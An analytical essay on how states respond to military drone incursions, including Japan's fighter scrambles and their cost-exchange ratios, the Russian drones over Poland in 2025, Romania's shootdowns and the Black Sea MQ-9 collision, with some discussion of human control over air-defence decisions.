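A scramble starts when ground radar picks up an aircraft heading for Japan's air defence identification zone. If controllers cannot match it to a filed flight plan, they launch fighters kept on alert, normally in pairs. In fiscal 2016, Japan launched 2,336 fighters for 1,168 scrambles, according to Brookings' *Ensuring Japan's Future Air Security* (2018). The pilots find the aircraft, identify it by eye, photograph it and follow it. If it heads for national airspace, they warn it by radio and can then fire flares, as Japanese pilots did when a Russian patrol aircraft entered the airspace off Hokkaido in September 2024. A drone has no crew to hear the radio or see the flares, so a warning works only if it reaches the operator through the drone's own link.

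Propeller drones cruise far more slowly than jets, so fighter pilots have to weave or circle to keep them in sight. High-flying drones are hard to inspect at all. Kawakami puts the operating height of the WZ-7, the type reported over Pratas, at 18,000 metres, and notes that Japan increasingly cannot tell which type it has met. The Joint Staff lists all 17 drones that passed Yonaguni in fiscal 2025 as "presumed" Chinese and gives no type. It may know more than it publishes, but on the public record most of the launches to meet them did not identify the aircraft, which is the main purpose of an interception.

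Each launch burns fuel, wears out parts and uses up some of the limited hours an airframe can fly before it must be rebuilt or scrapped. It also takes mechanics away from other aircraft. Pilots learn little about combat from an hour beside a drone flying straight and level, so Japan must either pay for these flights on top of normal training or let them replace training and accept less skilled pilots. A pair of fighters sent towards Yonaguni is also unavailable to intercept a bomber elsewhere. Brookings (2025) describes the burden as lopsided in both human and financial terms, and doubts that Japan can sustain it indefinitely.

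### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends on a response, divided by what the intruder spends to provoke it. A ratio of 20 means that the defender spends 20 yen for each yen the intruder spends. For a scramble it depends on four quantities:

ratio = (price of an hour for a fighter pair ÷ price of an hour for the drone) × (hours the pairs fly ÷ hours the drone flies)

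The best public figure for the relative cost is from the newspaper Nikkei, which reported in 2023, according to Asia Times, that sending crewed fighters costs 40 times as much as a comparable drone mission. The example below assumes that this ratio applies to the hourly cost of a pair of fighters, and that a Chinese drone costs about as much per hour as a Japanese one would. It measures costs in drone-hours, so each hour flown by a pair of fighters costs 40 drone-hours.

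The remaining assumptions are about flying time. Yonaguni is roughly 500 km, or half an hour by jet, from the fighter base at Naha, on Okinawa. Each pair of fighters stays with the drone for an hour and a half before another pair relieves it, so a pair flies for two and a half hours in all. The drone needs two hours to reach the area and two to get home. The example leaves out tankers, radar aircraft and all purchase prices.

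| Time the drone spends in the area | Drone's whole flight | Pairs needed to escort it throughout | Ratio with full escort | Ratio if one pair identifies it and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 1 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 hours | 7 hours | 2 | 29 | 9 |
| 6 hours | 10 hours | 4 | 40 | 6 |
| 12 hours | 16 hours | 8 | 50 | 4 |

In the last column, the two fighters spend half an hour beside the drone, so they fly for an hour and a half in total. This costs as much as 60 hours of drone flight, however long the drone stays.

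The ratio depends more on how long the escort stays than on how long the drone does. With a full escort, it gets worse as the intrusion gets longer, because every relief pair has to fly out and back. *Japan Intercepts China's TB-001 Attack Drone* (2026), an article on the company blog of MiGFlug, gives the TB-001's endurance as up to about 40 hours. A flight that long, with 36 hours in the area, would require 24 pairs and raise the ratio to 60. If the fighters only identify the drone, a longer flight improves the ratio, because the intruder pays for hours that draw no response.

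Six hours is a reasonable guess for a typical visit. On 24 November 2025 Japan tracked a single presumed Chinese drone from the morning into the afternoon, according to the Ministry of Defense's *Presumed Chinese aircraft activity around Japan* (2025). The assumption that a fighter pair costs 40 times as much per hour as the drone is much less certain. If the pair costs only ten times as much, every ratio in the table falls to a quarter, and a six-hour visit with a full escort costs Japan ten times what it costs China. That is still a bad exchange for Japan, though it could afford 16 such visits a year.

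### Taiwan's change of practice

Taiwan faced far more flights than Japan and stopped sending fighters to meet every one. In October 2020 its defence minister, Yen De-fa, told legislators that the air force had scrambled 2,972 times against Chinese aircraft that year, at a cost of NT$25.5 billion (about US$886 million), Reuters reported. That is roughly US$300,000 a scramble, which is too much for fuel alone and probably includes some maintenance and salaries. In March 2021 the deputy minister, Chang Che-ping, said that missile units on the ground, rather than fighters, were tracking many of the flights.

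The crews of those units are already on duty, so tracking one more aircraft costs almost nothing, and no pilot has to go near the intruder. But a radar operator cannot read an aircraft's markings or see what it carries under its wings. Tracking an aircraft also reveals the radar's position and signal, which a reconnaissance flight may have come to collect.

### When Japan may fire

For many years, Japan could do little about a drone except send fighters to observe it. Its officials were debating whether to shoot drones down after China began flying them around the Senkakus in 2013, according to Defence Blog's *Japan debates shooting down Chinese drones over Diaoyutai*. The obstacle was a rule that let pilots fire on an intruder only in self-defence or to avert an emergency. The rule made sense for crewed aircraft, but an unarmed drone taking photographs threatens nobody, so a pilot could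 follow one over a Japanese island and never be allowed to shoot.

In February 2023 the defence ministry announced a new reading of the law that lets troops use weapons against uncrewed aircraft outside those two cases (Stegeman 2026, *Grey-zone drones*). The cabinet made it government policy in June 2025. The use of force no longer requires an immediate threat to human life, according to CUAS Hub's *Japan shows increasing concern over Chinese drone presence*.

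The new rule relaxes the conditions for firing only when the target has no crew. A person still decides whether to shoot, so human control is unchanged. The rule has not applied to the flights in the table, because it covers intruders in Japanese airspace and the drones have stayed outside it. It may be one reason Chinese planners keep them out, but the drones were already avoiding Japanese airspace before 2023.

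### Meeting drones with drones

Brookings suggested using drones for scrambles in 2018, and in 2023 Japan planned to try it, first to follow warships and later aircraft. Progress has been slow. Xing Xiaojing reported in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* in 2025 that Yoshida, by then retired, had called using drones against airspace violations a subject for future study. The most likely candidate is the MQ-9B SeaGuardian, a large American patrol drone. Japan's defence ministry asked for 77 billion yen in its fiscal 2026 budget, mainly to buy four of them.

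A SeaGuardian is much slower than a fighter, so it would have to be in the air before the intruder arrived. On the assumptions above, keeping one aloft day and night for a year takes 8,760 drone-hours. Escorting 16 drones with fighters for six hours each, about what fiscal 2025 might have required, would cost as much as 6,400 drone-hours. The standing patrol becomes cheaper only at about 22 visits a year, which Japan passed in fiscal 2024 and has not reached since. The patrol would also watch ships, which might justify the expense by itself. But sending one pair of fighters to identify each drone and return to base would have cost the equivalent of only 960 drone-hours.

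The smaller interceptors that Japan began planning to test in 2026 are meant for lighter, lower-flying drones. In June the defence ministry's procurement agency asked companies for drones that could stop uncrewed aircraft weighing up to 600 kg and flying below about 18,000 feet (5,500 metres), and named the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone as an example. By Kawakami's figures, every Chinese type that Japan has identified near its islands is heavier and flies higher, and the lightest, the BZK-007, weighs 700 kg and operates at 7,500 metres. C4ISRNET's *Japan joins the global craze to field interceptor drones* (2026) reports that the ministry wants designs that have already shot down Shahed-like drones and has held talks with Terra Drone, a Japanese company with Ukrainian partners.

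Similar interceptors would guard radar sites against mass attack. The ministry's request for proposals in May specified that equipment on the ground should guide them automatically, and ruled out models that a person flies by watching a camera feed. At most two people would run the whole system. One of them could still order each launch, but would have very little time to consider each drone if many arrived at once. The interceptors are part of a larger coastal defence plan called SHIELD and are meant for war, not for use against a drone photographing Okinawa from international airspace.

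Sending a patrol drone as an escort would save money and keep Japanese pilots out of danger. They are the only people at risk when fighters meet a drone, since the intruder has no crew. In December 2025 fighters from a Chinese aircraft carrier intermittently pointed their radars at Japanese F-15s that were monitoring them, which a pilot may take as preparation to fire. If Japan had used drones instead of the F-15s, the encounter would not have put its pilots at risk.

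Japan's protest would have carried less weight for the same reason. A fighter beside an intruder is, in a small way, a costly signal, because it shows that Japan will put its own people there. Japan probably loses little by giving up that signal over the Miyako Strait, where China has every right to fly. Around the Senkakus, however, sending pilots is one of the ways Japan demonstrates that it administers the islands, and Beijing could present a switch to drones as a retreat.

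### Are the flights meant to exhaust Japan?

Commentators often treat drone flights as a campaign to wear out Japan's air force. Stegeman thinks they were "likely intended to test and strain" its readiness, but he infers this from the pattern of flights, and no Chinese order or statement to that effect is public. Chinese officers' public statements about flights near Japan suggest displeasure. ABC Color's *Japón desplegó cazas al detectar aviones militares chinos* (2026) reports that a bomber and two intelligence aircraft flew near the Danjo Islands, off Nagasaki, on 2 December 2026, and that a Chinese military spokesman announced patrols in response to unspecified Japanese provocations.

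China does not appear to be using drones to wear down Japan's fighter force. Japan scrambled against Chinese aircraft 366 times in fiscal 2025, and drones were involved on 16 publicised occasions. Even if each occasion had required four separate launches, drones would have accounted for less than a fifth of the total. China has the industry to send a cheap drone every day if it wanted to tire out Okinawa's pilots.

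The timing of the drone flights also fits badly with the idea that China uses them to put pressure on Japan. Relations deteriorated sharply in November 2025, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan might justify Japanese military action. The Joint Staff then listed no Chinese drones between 24 November and 12 June, though it publishes only a selection of flights. In December it listed carrier fighters and bombers, all with crews, so if Beijing was putting pressure on Tokyo that winter, it apparently preferred to use crewed aircraft.

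The evidence for surveillance is better. Two Chinese drones and a crewed reconnaissance aircraft flew out past Japan's islands on the day the Japanese-American exercise Keen Sword opened in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Japan scrambles fighters over Chinese aircraft and drones between islands*. Japan was about to deploy a new anti-ship missile in Kyushu for the exercise, and an American carrier had just arrived. Kawakami suggests other uses, including practice at assessing missile strikes after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and work with the carrier *Shandong* in 2023, but marks both with a question mark.

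Drone flights can wear down Japan's fighter force and also gather intelligence, including from the scramble itself. On 12 June 2026 a TB-001 drone flew with a Y-9, a crewed aircraft that collects radar and radio signals. Il Giornale's *Velivoli cinesi intercettati dai caccia* (2026) points out that such a pair can record how quickly Japan's fighters arrive and how its air defences work. A defender that always responds in full reveals more each time, while also paying for each response.

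Chinese aircraft flew near Taiwan far more often in 2024 than in 2021, even though Taiwan had stopped sending pilots up to meet them every time. This is rough evidence that China was not flying mainly to exhaust those pilots.

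## Russian drones in Polish airspace, September 2025

More than thirty Russian drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a large Russian air raid on Ukraine. Poland has no nuclear weapons, but the United States, Britain and France are bound by treaty to help defend it. NATO fired on Russian drones that night, whereas neither Taiwan nor Japan has ever shot down a Chinese military drone.

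### Seven hours

*30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?*, the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's account of the closed criminal investigation, puts the first crossing at about 11.30 p.m. and the last at around 6.30 a.m. Investigators traced the flights to mobile launchers in western Russia and occupied Ukraine. Several drones passed over Belarus on the way. One reached Mniszków, in central Poland, 300 km from the Belarusian border, and another came down near Elbląg in the north. They fell when their fuel ran out.

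The drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia mixes with armed drones so that Ukrainian defenders waste ammunition on them. Most had no warhead, and prosecutors found no explosives in the first ones they recovered around Lublin. General Maciej Klisz, the operational commander of Poland's armed forces, warned against dismissing them as cardboard, because Ukraine had reported explosives in some decoys (Polskie Radio, *Polish general says dozens of Russian drones headed toward Poland*, 2025).

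Poland took a year to settle how many drones had entered its airspace. On the first day the foreign minister counted 19 breaches of the border (Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*). The prime minister, Donald Tusk, then put the number of drones at 21, and Klisz later put it at 23. The investigation ended with a count of more than 30 drones, in 27 places. AP's *NATO’s first battle with Russian drones inside its own borders* reported that NATO's top commander in Europe, the American general Alexus Grynkewich, said the day after the incursion that he could not tell with any confidence whether there had been 20 drones or 10.

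Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down three or four of the drones, and the rest flew on until they crashed. An Italian radar aircraft and an allied tanker supported the fighters, and German Patriot missile units in Poland went on high alert, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Dutch F-35s shoot down Russian drones over Poland* (2025).

At least three missiles fired at the drones missed. One hit a field and another a wood. The third, an AIM-9X Sidewinder from a Dutch F-35, exploded on the roof of a house in the village of Wyryki-Wola and damaged neighbouring buildings and two cars, according to hromadske's *Poland closes probe into F-35 missile that hit house* (2026). Nobody was hurt. In captions, the press at first attributed the damage to a falling Russian drone.

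### Who could fire

Deputy defence minister Bejda (2025) told parliament that a 1990 Polish law on protecting the border lets the operational commander decide to destroy an aircraft that has entered without permission. Klisz therefore needed no government approval. The army's chief of staff, General Wiesław Kukuła, said that Klisz set the priorities from the air operations centre while the politicians present "did not interfere". Pilots had advance consent to destroy anything that threatened Poland, according to Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones* (2025).

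Prosecutors add that Klisz directly ordered the launch of the missile that hit the house. The two accounts are compatible if the commander chose which drones to destroy and each pilot judged when the shot was clear. In that case, two people controlled the shot, and the missile still hit a house. Human control establishes who is responsible for a shot but does not make the missile more accurate.

Kukuła also said that his forces did not waste resources on the smallest objects and concentrated on missiles and armed drones. That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because decoys are built to be mistaken for armed drones. AP notes that Ukrainian air defences, with far more practice, cannot easily tell the two apart. Poland has kept secret which types its pilots and their allies shot down, so the public cannot check how well they distinguished decoys from armed drones.

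### Test, jamming or carelessness

Aleksandr Volgarev, Russia's deputy permanent representative, told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) that Russia had planned no strikes on Polish territory, that the drones in question could fly no more than 700 km, and that the Russian defence ministry was ready to consult its Polish counterpart (Volgarev, 2025).

The range figure does little to support the denial. Poland is roughly 550 km in a straight line from the western edge of Russia's Bryansk region, one of the launch areas, so a drone with a 700 km range could reach it. Mniszków is more than 700 km from that edge, yet a drone fell there.

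Several governments concluded that Russia was testing NATO. Sikorski said that one or two drones might be a malfunction but that 19 could not be an accident. PRIO's *Moscow downplays drone incursion on Poland* (2025) says that an accident cannot be ruled out, but that one is unlikely to have coincided so closely with Zapad-2025, a large exercise Russia and Belarus were about to begin. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare specialist at the Royal United Services Institute, told AP that a jammed drone would normally land or turn back. He said that a drone navigating by gyroscope without a satellite signal could have flown so deep into Poland only if somebody had programmed it to.

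The best evidence for an accident comes from a CNN report by Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand, *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*, which is based on conversations with a dozen American and Western officials. A senior Western intelligence official said the flight paths looked like those of lost drones trying to recover a GPS signal, which would fit Ukrainian jamming. Belarus had also warned Poland that stray drones were coming, and the official doubted Russia would let its ally announce a deliberate probe. A senior American officer put the odds that the incursion was deliberate at 50-50.

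Most of the other facts fit both an accident and a deliberate probe. Russia programs drones in bulk, so twenty with the same settings might go astray together. Unarmed decoys would suit a probe that was meant to kill nobody, but Russia sends decoys on nearly every raid. The Polish SIM cards in some of the wrecks could be evidence of intent, since a drone with a mobile modem can use Polish phone masts to send pictures and take commands. But two months earlier, Ukrainians had found Polish and Lithuanian cards in drones that came down around Kyiv and Kirovohrad, far from Poland. Those flights may have been trials for September, as some Ukrainian analysts believe, or Russian suppliers may have bought whatever cards they could get.

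Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, suggested to CNN that the flight was "intentional to make it look unintentional". That is possible, but no evidence could count against the theory, because any sign of an accident could be read as part of the deception.

The Polish investigation closed without identifying who ordered the flight. According to Rzeczpospolita's sources, investigators lean towards a deliberate test of Polish procedures, also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles, but their reasoning is classified. Perhaps the most likely explanation falls between a deliberate test and an accident, with planners routing decoys close to Poland and not much caring if some crossed. The defender would see the same thing on radar in all three cases.

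### The price per shot

PRIO puts the cost of building a Gerbera at $3,000 to $5,000. A Sidewinder costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The calculation below assumes $400,000 per missile and $4,000 per drone. It counts only the cost of missiles, not sorties, which were the main expense in Japan's case.

Three hits and three misses mean the defenders fired at least six missiles, which cost $2.4 million if all were Sidewinders. The three drones destroyed were worth $12,000 if they were Gerberas, which gives a cost-exchange ratio of 200. But Russia paid for all thirty drones, about $120,000 at the same price, which lowers the ratio to 20. The second ratio better reflects what the night cost each side, and it is lower only because the defenders did not fire at most of the drones.

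Kukuła rejected the comparison. He said the value of what a drone can destroy is what matters, and that Poland would fire a missile "a hundred times more expensive" to save one Polish life. At these prices, one Sidewinder does cost a hundred times as much as one Gerbera. His argument is sound for an armed drone heading for a town but weaker for an unarmed decoy, and the pilot may not know which one is ahead.

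Military resources limit interceptions more tightly than money does. Arun Dawson, an air power researcher at King's College London, pointed out in Newsweek interviews carried by the Bulgarian news site Vesti that each interception uses up scarce missiles, flying hours and crew readiness that NATO might need against a much more dangerous threat. Firing two missiles at each of 200 drones would use 400 missiles in a night.

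### Interceptor drones and the step a person approves

In November 2025 Poland and Romania began fielding Merops, an American system small enough to fit in a pickup truck, which launches a propeller-driven interceptor costing about $15,000. The interceptor still costs nearly four times as much as a $4,000 Gerbera, but less than the larger Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?* (2026) puts the price of a Sidewinder at about ten times that of a piston-engined Geran, which implies a drone price of about $40,000 on the assumptions above.

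In an interception with such a system, a radar or another sensor picks up an object, and software proposes a track and a likely type. A soldier decides that the object is hostile and approves a launch. The interceptor flies towards the target under an operator's control or by itself, and its own sensors can steer the final approach even if jamming has cut the radio link.

The person therefore approves the target and the launch, and the software then follows the target. This is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target. But the distinction is less clear than it sounds, because once the link is lost nobody can call off the interceptor, and if a second aircraft flies into view, the interceptor's sensors determine which of the two it follows.

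### Pressure to automate

Thirty drones in seven hours is an average of one every fourteen minutes, which leaves time for a general to consider each of them. Vesti reported that 999 drones were sent against Ukraine within a single day in 2026, an average of one every 86 seconds, though Russia did not space them evenly. If 200 drones crossed a border in an hour, an officer approving each launch against them would have an average of 18 seconds per decision.

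Warning time is also short. A propeller drone at 180 km/h covers 50 km in about 17 minutes, and a jet-powered one at 500 km/h in six. Defenders often get less warning than that. In a second letter to parliament, Bejda (2026) wrote that most violations of Polish airspace involve objects that military radar does not detect at all, and that the physics of radar makes it impossible to always identify objects fully and immediately.

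An armed force short of time can have one officer approve targets as a group instead of one by one. It can also set a zone where the system may fire at anything that matches a description, with on-the-loop supervision like that of a warship's close-in guns. Over land, though, other aircraft share the airspace. On the night of the incursion, F-16s, F-35s and three types of military helicopter were also flying over eastern Poland. On a normal evening there would be air ambulances and light aircraft, which fly about as low and as slowly as a Shahed.

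Air defences have mistaken friendly and civilian aircraft for missiles before. In 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado after its software classified the jet as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. In January 2020 a human operator in Iran mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile. He could not reach his superiors, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired, killing all 176 people aboard. Requiring human approval gives little protection when the person has ten seconds to decide and no better information than the machine.

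Reducing the number of objects a person has to identify may do more good. After the September incursion, Poland banned civilian drones along its eastern border until December and let small aircraft fly there only by day, with a flight plan, a transponder and a radio. An unidentified object in that area was then much more likely to be an intruder. The restrictions burdened private pilots, and a government could not easily impose them around a busy airport.

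### Article 4 and Eastern Sentry

Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which any member can request when it believes its security is under threat and which commits nobody to fight. It did not invoke Article 5, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The allies met the same day, and on 12 September NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence from the Baltic to the Black Sea. NATO (2025) quotes him describing the incursion as the largest concentration of violations of NATO airspace, though not an isolated incident. The first contributions were modest, with France contributing three Rafales, Germany four Eurofighters, and Denmark two F-16s and a frigate.

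The allies disagreed about what had happened. US President Donald Trump said the flight "could have been a mistake", and Tusk publicly replied that it was not. Rutte avoided the argument by calling the incursion reckless whether or not Russia had intended it.

### More drones, and quicker shots

Romania's experience in 2026 was worse. A drone damaged a building in the border city of Galați in April. On 29 May a Geran-2 hit a block of flats there and injured a woman and a child. Two F-16s were already in the air but did not stop it because radar had lost contact with the drone minutes before. A 2025 law allowed Romanian forces to shoot down drones, but they first did so in July 2026. Defence24 attributes the harder line to the injuries.

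| Date in 2026 | Where NATO fighters shot the drone down | Time after it entered Romania |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Over land, halfway to Bucharest | 80 minutes |
| 26 July | Over the Black Sea | 11 minutes |
| 26 July | Over the Black Sea | 5 minutes |
| 17 October | Over the Black Sea (two jet-powered drones) | Within 4 minutes |

The pilots could fire at once over water. On 24 July they followed the drone until it was over empty fields, and the first missile, from an Italian Eurofighter, missed. Pilots seem to have grown more confident by 16 August, when Spanish F-18s shot down a Geran-2 over land only 24 km inside the border.

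In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament also loosened its rules, allowing the army to shoot down any drone that enters the country's airspace illegally, without first judging it dangerous. NATO fighters shot down a drone over Lithuania a year later, according to ABC News' *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares* (2026). Poland changed its procedures several times, shortening reaction times and altering the rules for using weapons, but Bejda gave no details. In August 2026, after a Russian cruise missile came down in Poland, NATO's ambassadors met again to discuss violations of Polish and Romanian airspace, according to Dumitrescu's *NATO firmly condemns Russia for violating Romanian, Polish airspace* (2026).

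In the spring of 2026, drones that Ukraine had launched at Russian oil ports came down in the Baltic states, and the dispute over Latvia's handling of them helped bring down its government. Hindustan Times' *Latvia says NATO jets activated after brief airspace threat* reports that Kyiv blames Russian jamming for pushing the drones off course, while Moscow says Ukraine uses NATO airspace as cover. If Kyiv is right, jamming can send long-range drones into a third country, which makes it more plausible that the Russian drones entered Poland by accident.

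The traffic also makes it harder to assign blame. Poland's defence minister warned in October that Russia holds many captured Ukrainian drones and could fly them into Poland under a false flag, according to Fakti.bg's *Poland drops case of drones with Polish SIM cards*. If so, Ukrainian markings on a wreck would be weak evidence of who launched the drone.

### Why it went no further

Luck was part of the reason nobody died on 10 September, when the warhead of a Dutch missile exploded on the roof of a house. Had it killed somebody inside, Poland would have had to explain that the missile was Dutch before it could accuse Russia. But deaths do not automatically lead to escalation. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Many people at first assumed it was Russian, but the allies waited until the evidence pointed to a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.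 After the injuries in Galați, Romania became quicker to shoot at drones but did nothing to Russia itself.

Doubt about whether Russia sent the drones deliberately explains Washington's mild response better than Warsaw's. The Polish government called the flight deliberate from the first morning, yet asked only for consultations and more aircraft. Something else must have restrained it, and the obvious candidate is fear of war with a nuclear power. NATO's conduct fits this explanation, because its fighters have treated the border as a limit. On 25 April 2026, British pilots over Romania had permission to fire but did not do so while five Russian drones flew just outside Romanian airspace. However, all these cases involved Russia, so they do not show how NATO would have behaved towards a neighbour without nuclear weapons.

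Procedures also helped limit the risk of escalation, though to a lesser extent. Klisz could act without a cabinet meeting, so no minister had to decide at three in the morning whether Poland was under attack. Invoking Article 4 let the government respond promptly and visibly without acting against Russia. Belarus, a Russian ally, passed warnings to Poland that night, and Poland sent back data about objects heading toward Belarus.

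Russia had lost only a few expendable decoys. It had no dead airmen to avenge and could deny responsibility. Later that month, three crewed Russian MiG-31 fighters spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*). The jets could have done far more damage than a Gerbera drone, but NATO did not fire at them.

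## A Russian fighter and an American drone over the Black Sea, March 2023

On the morning of 14 March 2023, a Russian Su-27 fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 Reaper over the Black Sea, and the Reaper's remote crew had to bring it down in the water. The Reaper was a large and expensive surveillance aircraft, unlike the decoys that Russia later sent into Poland. It was patrolling near Ukraine, which the United States was arming in its war against Russia, but Washington did not retaliate.

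### The collision

Two Su-27s made 19 passes at the Reaper in a little over half an hour, about 75 miles (120 km) south-west of Crimea, according to CBS News' *Moscow will try to retrieve U.S. drone wreckage in Black Sea*. They flew in front of it to hit it with their exhaust and tried to drench it in fuel. American officials thought the aim was to throw the drone off course or disable its surveillance equipment, according to NBC Boston's *Russian leadership approved aggressive actions of jets that damaged U.S. drone*. U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) gives the time of the collision as about 7.03 a.m. central European time.

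Two days later the Pentagon released 42 seconds of video from the drone's camera. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) describes two passes. On the first, a jet approaches from behind, releases fuel and flies over the drone, whose tail propeller is still intact afterwards. On the second, the jet comes closer and the camera feed cuts out for about a minute, most of which the military removed from the released video. When the picture returns, one propeller blade is damaged.

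Russia's defence ministry denied any contact. According to TASS's *US drone violates boundaries of airspace regime established for special operation* (2023), the ministry said that the drone manoeuvred abruptly, lost control and fell into the sea, and that the Russian jets used no weapons. The video does not show the moment of impact, so it does not strictly disprove the ministry's account. But an abrupt manoeuvre would not explain why the propeller was intact before the second pass and damaged after it.

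The two governments also disagreed about whether the drone should have been there. Russia had announced a restricted zone over the sea for the duration of its war in Ukraine, and said the Reaper had entered it with its transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's identity, switched off. The United States said the drone was in international airspace. Both can be true, because announcing a restricted zone does not extend national airspace.

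American officials were sure that the harassment was deliberate, but not that the pilot had meant to hit the drone. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, drew that distinction at a news briefing the next day (Rev, *Defense Secretary Austin and Gen. Milley Hold News Briefing*, 2023). Officials told CBS that the pilot had probably wanted the drone to fly into a cloud of fuel and had pulled up too soon, which one of them called "just bad piloting." Ramming the drone on purpose would have been a strange choice, since the Russian pilot was the only person who could have been killed. General James Hecker, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said the collision nearly brought down both aircraft.

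Reports conflict on who approved the harassment. NBC's sources said the highest levels of the Kremlin approved it. CNN's sources, in a story carried by ABC 17 News, attributed the order to senior defence officials and saw no sign that the Kremlin knew. Ukraine's security council secretary, Oleksiy Danilov, called the incident a signal that Putin was ready to widen the war. But Russia denied touching the drone, which it had little reason to do if it wanted to send that signal.

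People made all the decisions in this encounter, so the collision was a failure of human judgement under full human control.

### The wreck, the medals and the new routes

The Reaper sank in 4,000 to 5,000 feet of water (1,200 to 1,500 metres). The United States had no warships in the Black Sea, and Russian forces reached the debris within about a day. Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said on television that he did not know whether Russia could retrieve the drone, "but it has to be done". American officials believed that the Russians collected only bits of fibreglass and similar fragments. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023), citing CNN, reported that the drone's operators had taken steps to erase its sensitive software before it hit the water.

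The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Shoigu, and Milley spoke to the head of Russia's general staff. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador. Asked whether the collision was an act of war, Milley declined to say, and said the United States should investigate and "move on". Washington did not ask for an apology, according to the US Department of Defense transcript *Pentagon Press Secretary Brig. Gen. Pat Ryder Holds an On-Camera Press Briefing*, in which a reporter complains that the department had offered only "quite a soft expression of concern".

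Shoigu blamed the incident on American spying and disregard for the restricted zone. TASS reported that on 22 March he gave the pilots Orders of Courage for preventing the drone from violating the zone. This wording let Russia reward the pilots for the result without admitting that one of its jets had hit the drone.

Austin promised that the United States would keep flying "wherever international law allows". A Global Hawk, a larger drone that flies much higher, went to the region on 17 March, according to *U.S. resumes drone flights over Black Sea after Russia intercept* (Reuters, 2023). But the flights moved south, away from Crimea, "to avoid being too provocative", an official told Liebermann and Sciutto (*US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea after collision*, 2023).

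The new routes kept drones more than 40 nautical miles (74 km) from the Ukrainian coast. Russia had brought about this change with some damage to one fighter. A senior officer said the change "definitely limits our ability to gather intelligence" (Sciutto, 2023, *New US drone routes over Black Sea 'definitely limit' intelligence gathering*). Satellites could fill only part of the gap because they pass over a target quickly. The officer also described a worry that the old routes would be hard to resume. Schelling had the same worry about any commitment that a rival wears down in small steps.

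### Hainan Island, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an EP-3, a US Navy surveillance aircraft, over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at an air base on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days.

In both collisions, an American aircraft was collecting intelligence in what Washington considered international airspace, a fighter pilot flew too close, and each government blamed the other. China honoured Wang as a martyr, and Russia later decorated its pilots. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* cites Wang's flying as a deadly mistake by a highly trained person, and the Black Sea incident as evidence that bad human behaviour also affects drones.

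The aftermath was very different, largely because China had the crew. Beijing demanded an apology before it would release them, and the United States eventually wrote that it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without permission. Washington published video of one of Wang's earlier close passes only after the crew were home. In 2023 it could release its video within two days, since no American was in Russian hands. China also had an almost complete aircraft to examine, which it returned in pieces that July, while Russia had to search the seabed for wreckage.

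Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and an officer in the US Air Force reserve, makes a similar point about 1960, when the Soviet Union captured the American pilot Gary Powers and so wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. He says in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if Powers's aircraft had been a drone. Moscow would have been embarrassed to admit that an aircraft had violated its airspace, and Washington could have ignored the matter.

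But the man who died in 2001 was Wang, the interceptor's pilot. If the EP-3 had been a drone, 24 Americans would have avoided danger and captivity, but Wang might still have died. The Russian pilot over the Black Sea was also at risk. If his Su-27 had crashed too and he had died, Russia could have blamed the American drone, and Shoigu's call with Austin would have been much harder.

In 2001, the presence of a crew made the dispute longer and more humiliating for Washington, but it did not lead to fighting. Both governments wanted to end the dispute, and American surveillance flights resumed in May.

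### Two Turkish shootdowns

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed over its border from Syria, where Russia had just entered the civil war. A month later, Turkish fighters shot down a crewed Russian bomber in the same border area. Rebels killed one of its two airmen as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt.

Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone and did not visibly retaliate, according to Lin-Greenberg (2022) in *Wargame of Drones*. After it lost the jet, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria and restricted trade and tourism with Turkey. Lin-Greenberg calls the milder reaction to lost drones "remote-controlled restraint" and has tested the idea in wargames.

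Inkstick's *Ladder Theory* describes the two shootdowns as "a grim A-B test". They are unusually comparable, since they involved the same governments and the same border and happened only weeks apart. But they differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew. The drone was small and cheap, and Russia denied having lost one, so it could not openly retaliate. The jet was a valuable bomber, and its fall was shown on television around the world. It was also the second Russian aircraft that Turkey had shot down, and a government that overlooks one loss may not overlook another.

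Some of these differences result from having no crew. Lin-Greenberg notes that a government can more easily disavow a lost drone because nobody is dead or in prison. If Russia's silence in October depended on its denial, the absence of a crew still helped by making the denial possible. The differences in price and in the order of the two events are separate from the absence of a crew, and a single pair of cases cannot show how much each contributed.

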